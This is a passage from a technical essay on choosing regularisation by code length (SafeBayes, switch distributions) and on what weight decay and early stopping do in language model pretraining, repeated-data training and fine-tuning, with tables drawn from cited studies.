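where E is the average over the parameters θ, weighted by how well they fit the earlier examples. Suppose two equally weighted models give a binary label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, so the ordinary loss is 1 bit, but the average of their separate losses is 1.74 bits. If both models gave a probability of 0.5, both losses would be 1 bit. SafeBayes therefore penalises mixtures whose members disagree.

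In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose η ≈ 0.4 and predicted well. Across the experiments, it did much better than standard Bayesian inference and cross-validation when the noise model was wrong, and hardly worse than standard Bayesian inference when the noise model was correct. Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to determine whether similar problems occur in real data.

Another version of SafeBayes predicts with the average parameters. In ridge regression with fixed noise, it chooses η to minimise the sum of squared prediction errors. A sequential code that uses one trained network at a time and a fixed noise variance ranks settings by the same sum, so it should avoid this failure. The risk is greater for methods that average over many sets of weights, including marginal likelihood.

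### Comparing the remedies

When learning curves cross, one can leave out the early bits, allow switches between settings, or choose the setting again as data arrive. The table applies these methods to the first example, ignoring chance variation.

| Method | Chooses weak decay from about label | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full code length | 5,000 | Early losses count as much as late ones |
| Leave out the first 10% | 3,570 | Many early losses still count |
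| Leave out the first half | 1,670 | Only half the labels count |
| Switch distribution | 1,200 | About 20 extra bits for the switch |
| Choose again every 500 labels, using the latest block | 1,500 | Each choice depends on only 500 labels |

All these methods can use the same training runs, in which every candidate trains on successively larger parts of the data. Choosing again adds no bits to the message, because the receiver can make the same choice from the labels already sent. But running a separate cross-validation for each new choice would multiply the amount of training.

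Small differences are harder to detect. Suppose weak decay's advantage after label 1,000 were only 0.01 bits per label, and the difference on a single label had a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. Over a block of 500 labels, weak decay's expected lead would be 5 bits with a standard deviation of 11, so the latest block would favour the worse setting about a third of the time. The switch distribution would need about 2,000 labels to offset its 20 bits. Holding out half of 10,000 labels would give an expected lead of 50 bits with a standard deviation of 35.

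To choose weight decay for a single final network, it seems best to search over σ instead of λ and leave out the early part of the sequence. Abolfazli and colleagues showed that the exact cut-off matters little. The switch distribution is more useful when the total code length matters or when nobody knows where the curves cross. None of these methods can detect a crossing beyond the last label, so the search would have to be repeated if the dataset grew from 900 labels to 2,000.

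## What do early stopping and weight decay do in language model training?

Language models are first trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. If this stage, called pretraining, uses each text only once, there is little overfitting for early stopping or weight decay to prevent. Overfitting becomes a problem again when developers run short of text and repeat it, or when they fine-tune the model on a small dataset.

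There are two explanations for why the regularisers might help. The simplicity explanation is that they keep the model from storing accidental patterns in its training data. The optimisation explanation is that they make training work better, for example by changing the effective learning rate or improving numerical stability.

### One pass over fresh text

During a single pass, adding up the loss on each batch, measured before the network learns from it, gives a sequential code length for the data. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) adds the length of the training code to this sum, but that length is negligible for a large corpus. Every batch is new text, so training and validation loss fall together, and a run normally ends when it has used its planned amount of text.

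The bits needed to encode the model matter much less here than in the image experiments. Han, Bordt and colleagues studied a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 210 billion tokens (*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, 2026). Its validation loss was 2.6088 in natural-log units, or 3.76 bits per token. At that rate, encoding 210 billion tokens takes about 790 billion bits, compared with 3.5 trillion if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely. Encoding all the weights uncompressed, at 16 bits each, would add only 24 billion bits.

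### Why the summed loss misjudges the final model

Most pretraining runs lower the learning rate towards the end. While the rate is high, the steps overshoot, so the loss stays higher than it would if the weights could settle. Lowering the rate removes much of this excess, but by then most of the sum has accumulated. The table shows two invented runs of 100 billion tokens.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
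| Bits per token, first 80 billion | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Bits per token, last 20 billion | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Total, billions of bits | 416 | 424 |
| Final loss, bits per token | 3.9 | 3.8 |

Run A has the shorter code, but run B ends with the better model. The loss after 50 billion tokens comes from a network in the middle of its schedule, and it would have been lower if the schedule had ended there. The sum of the losses is a valid code length for one continuous run, but it is not the area under a learning curve of finished models. Leaving out the early predictions helps only if the cut-off is close to the end of the run.

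Real training runs show a similar mismatch. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried three peak learning rates. The losses fell at different speeds but ended almost equal once the learning rate had come down, so summing the losses over training would have exaggerated the differences between the runs.

The late drop also distorts estimates of how much the model has learned. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the area between the loss curve and the final loss as a crude estimate of the model's description length. If the final drop in learning rate lowers the loss by 0.1 bits per token, the area over 100 billion tokens grows by about 10 billion bits, although the model may have learned little new about the text. *Requential Coding* (2026) also objects that the randomness of the data inflates this estimate. In its experiments, the estimates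 were similar for text, images and random strings.

### Weight decay in a single pass

Ni and colleagues trained autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it, and diffusion language models, which fill in randomly hidden tokens. Each model had a billion weights and was trained on 96 billion tokens, either with or without weight decay. Neither kind benefited from decay, and both learned faster without it, so the summed loss would also have been lower without it.

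Ni and colleagues still advise keeping some decay because the weights otherwise keep growing. Training often uses a 16-bit format that stores values between 128 and 256 only as whole numbers, so very large outputs lose precision. This reason for using decay concerns numerical stability rather than simplicity.

Han and colleagues found that weight decay can lower the loss in a single pass over the data, depending on how long training lasts. They varied the decay coefficient in two families of open models, Llama-2 and OLMo-2. The table shows which of the values they tried gave the lowest pretraining loss and which gave the best average performance after fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks.

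| Model | Tokens per weight | Training tokens | Best decay, pretraining loss | Best decay, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 10 billion | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 20 billion | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 20 | 30 billion | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 80 billion | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 140 | 210 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 |

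The usual default weight decay coefficient is 0.1. The two studies are compatible, since Ni and colleagues used about 96 tokens per weight, which is closer to the last row than to the others. The last two rows are less precise because Han and colleagues tried only three or four coefficients for them.

Training time explains the fall in the best coefficient. Under AdamW, the effect of an old update fades to 37% after about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. For the shorter OLMo-2 run, with a peak learning rate of 0.0004 and λ = 0.6, this takes about 4,200 steps, or 29% of the run. For the longer run, with λ = 0.1, it takes 25,000 steps, or 25% of the run. With the default λ of 0.1, weight decay would have had little time to take effect in the shorter run, which lasted only 14,300 steps.

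But the Gaussian code for the weights predicts almost the same fall. Its λ is inversely proportional to the amount of data, so seven times as much text would lower a λ of 0.6 to about 0.09. So the trend alone isn't enough to choose between the two accounts.

In the longer OLMo-2 run, raising the weight decay coefficient λ from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the loss from 2.6088 to 2.7064. Over 210 billion tokens, that adds about 30 billion bits to the encoded data. Sending every weight uncompressed takes only 24 billion bits, so simplifying the weights could not save enough to make up for the higher loss. For pretraining loss in a single pass, the optimisation account therefore seems to fit better.

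Strong weight decay appears to simplify these models in some respects. In OLMo-2 models trained on 20 tokens per weight, λ = 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the matrix that determines how strongly tokens attend to one another, while λ = 0.1 left it close to full rank. A second attention matrix stayed nearly full rank even at λ = 1.0. Stronger decay also narrowed the gap between the final model's training and validation loss, so the model retained less that was specific to its training text.

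### What pretraining loss misses

Han and colleagues call a model's ability to learn a new task during further training its plasticity. In the longer OLMo-2 run, the models with λ = 0.3 and 1.0 had a higher pretraining loss than the default model but did noticeably better on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. Stronger weight decay still helped when Han and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size.

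Choosing λ by pretraining loss, or by the code length of the pretraining text, may therefore give too small a value for a model that will later be fine-tuned. A more relevant score would be the code length of the fine-tuning labels, starting from each pretrained model, but nobody seems to have measured this. Han and colleagues report performance after fine-tuning on tens or hundreds of thousands of examples per task, so their results don't show whether the models with stronger decay learned from fewer examples.

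Before fine-tuning, however, stronger weight decay lowered average accuracy on five general benchmarks, from 61% with λ = 0.1 to 60% with 0.3 and 56% with 1.0. Han and colleagues suggest that lower rank and less overfitting may explain the gain in plasticity, but they note that this evidence is only correlational. The simplicity account is plausible here but untested.

### Repeated text

Ni and colleagues also trained models on one billion tokens repeated 96 times, which matched the total amount of training in their single-pass experiment. This time, removing weight decay severely worsened the autoregressive model's validation loss and benchmark results. The diffusion model was much less sensitive, though it also ended slightly better with decay. This comparison supports the simplicity account, because if decay affected only step size or numerical stability, removing it should have had similar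 effects in both experiments.

The usual amount of weight decay is too weak when training data is scarce. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on 200 million tokens. With λ = 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each. When they also tuned λ, the loss fell steadily as model size increased. The best values of λ were 0.8 for 150 million weights, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion. They estimated that the loss would approach 3.43 for very large models, compared with 3.75 for the best result without stronger decay.

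Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found much the same with 100 million distinct tokens. Losses in the next table are in natural-log units per token.

| Model size | Best epochs, λ = 0.1 | Loss | Best λ | Epochs with best λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 million | – | – | 0.4 | 32 | 3.616 |
| 140 million | 16 | 3.945 | 0.8 | 32 | 3.471 |
| 257 million | 8 | 3.880 | 1.6 | 16 | 3.422 |
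| 664 million | 32 | 3.822 | 1.6 | 16 | 3.367 |
| 1.4 billion | – | – | 3.2 | 16 | 3.340 |

Decay accounts for only part of the improvement of about 0.46, because Xu and colleagues also retuned the learning rate, which had been 0.0002 in the runs with λ = 0.1. For the model with 257 million weights, they raised the learning rate by a factor of 5 and λ by a factor of 16, so decay shrank the weights 80 times as fast.

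Comparing the coefficients alone also overstates how much more decay large models need. From the smallest model to the largest, the best λ rose eightfold, but the best learning rate fell tenfold. The shrinkage per step is the product of the two, so it was similar, at 0.4% for the smallest model and 0.32% for the largest.

The way the best λ changed with the amount of text is better evidence for the simplicity account. When Xu and colleagues raised the number of distinct tokens from 100 million to 400 million, the best λ fell fourfold for four of the five model sizes and twofold for the other. The Gaussian code predicts a fourfold fall. A rule that ties λ to the length of the run predicts an eightfold fall, because the number of training steps rose eightfold. The search tried values a factor of two apart, so this evidence is only suggestive.

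With 100 million tokens, the best settings make the effect of an update fade to 37% of its original size within 0.7 to 1.6 epochs. The model therefore loses much of what it learned from a text by the time it trains on that text again, which makes verbatim memorisation harder.

### Can early stopping replace strong decay?

Early stopping alone prevents the worst overfitting. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained models without weight decay at a constant learning rate. A model with 85 million weights reached its lowest validation loss after 9 to 14 epochs on datasets of 10 to 100 million tokens. On 100 million tokens, the best stopping point fell from 21 epochs to 6 as the number of weights rose from 11 million to 680 million.

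But early stopping cannot replace weight decay, because stronger decay can lower the loss even when every run is stopped at its best point. The clearest test comes from the diffusion models that Xu and colleagues trained, where they changed only the decay strength λ and picked the best epoch of each run in hindsight. Stronger decay lowered the best loss by 0.07, 0.12 and 0.29 for models with 140, 257 and 664 million weights.

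Early stopping and weight decay are only partial substitutes in language models. Strong decay did not remove the limit on useful training time in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, where the best models with tuned decay were still trained for only 8 or 16 epochs. The number of epochs also set the learning-rate schedule in these experiments, so choosing it is not quite the same as stopping a run partway. In linear regression, by contrast, stopping early brings no further benefit once the L2 penalty is strong enough.

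The best training length and weight decay change when several models' outputs are averaged. Kim and colleagues averaged independently trained models and found that each should train for about twice as many epochs as a model used alone, with half the weight decay. Each model then overfits more, but their errors partly cancel. Yang, Miao and Bordelon also found that averaging delays the best stopping point. By their fitted formula, each of four averaged models should train about 1.45 times as long as a single model.

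This doesn't necessarily contradict the simplicity account, even though four overfitted models take more bits to describe than one. Kim and colleagues trained a single model with 300 million weights partly on text generated by eight models of that size, and it kept 83% of the improvement. Much of what the eight models had learned therefore fitted into an eighth as many weights.

Description length still does not reliably predict the best stopping time. *Requential Coding* bounds the loss on new text by adding a penalty for the model's compressed size to the training loss. When text repeats, the penalty soon grows faster than the training loss falls, so the bound is lowest after about one epoch. The bound correctly predicts that overfitting will occur, but in the experiments with repeated text, training for many more epochs gave better models.

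### Fine-tuning on a small dataset

Fine-tuning usually lasts only two to five epochs. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, offer a theory of why so little training is enough. They study a transformer so wide that its output changes almost linearly with its weights during fine-tuning. Stopping at the right time then approximates a ridge penalty on the change from the pretrained weights. (The paper sets the penalty equal to the training time, apparently by mistake, because longer training corresponds to a weaker penalty.)

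The linear formula from the section on early stopping shows why a good starting point shortens training. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, the noise variance is 1 and the inputs have strength s = 1. If the weights start at zero and their true values have variance 1, the best stopping time is 6.9. If the weights start close enough that the remaining change has variance 0.01, the best stopping time falls to 2.4, because a longer run would mostly add noise.

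This fits the simplicity account well, provided the receiver already has the pretrained model. The sender then needs to describe only the change in the weights, and a Gaussian code for that change gives the same kind of penalty. A second reason for stopping, from Sun and Raskutti, is that errors in the linear approximation accumulate during training. This loosens their guarantee but doesn't necessarily make the model worse.

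They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, on different numbers of examples and stopped each run using held-out data, so their experiments do not test the stopping time. In the theory, tasks need fewer examples when the eigenvalues of a matrix computed from the pretrained network fall quickly. The order of the tasks matched this prediction, but the predicted differences are small. Halving the error should take about 3.5 times as many examples on product reviews and 3.9 times as many on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. In practice, the model needed fewer than 500 reviews to come close to its best accuracy and learned RTE much more slowly. How far the pretrained model is from each task may matter more than the eigenvalues.

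When training starts from a pretrained model, weight decay is not equivalent to early stopping, because it pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards their pretrained values. It also has little time to shrink the weights. Han and colleagues fine-tuned on up to 395,000 examples for three epochs, with a peak learning rate of 0.00001. A coefficient of 0.1 would shrink the weights by only about 1% over such a run. When Kim and colleagues continued training a pretrained Llama model on four billion tokens of mathematical text, smaller batches and repeated text raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 30.6% to 35.8%, but weight decay did not help.
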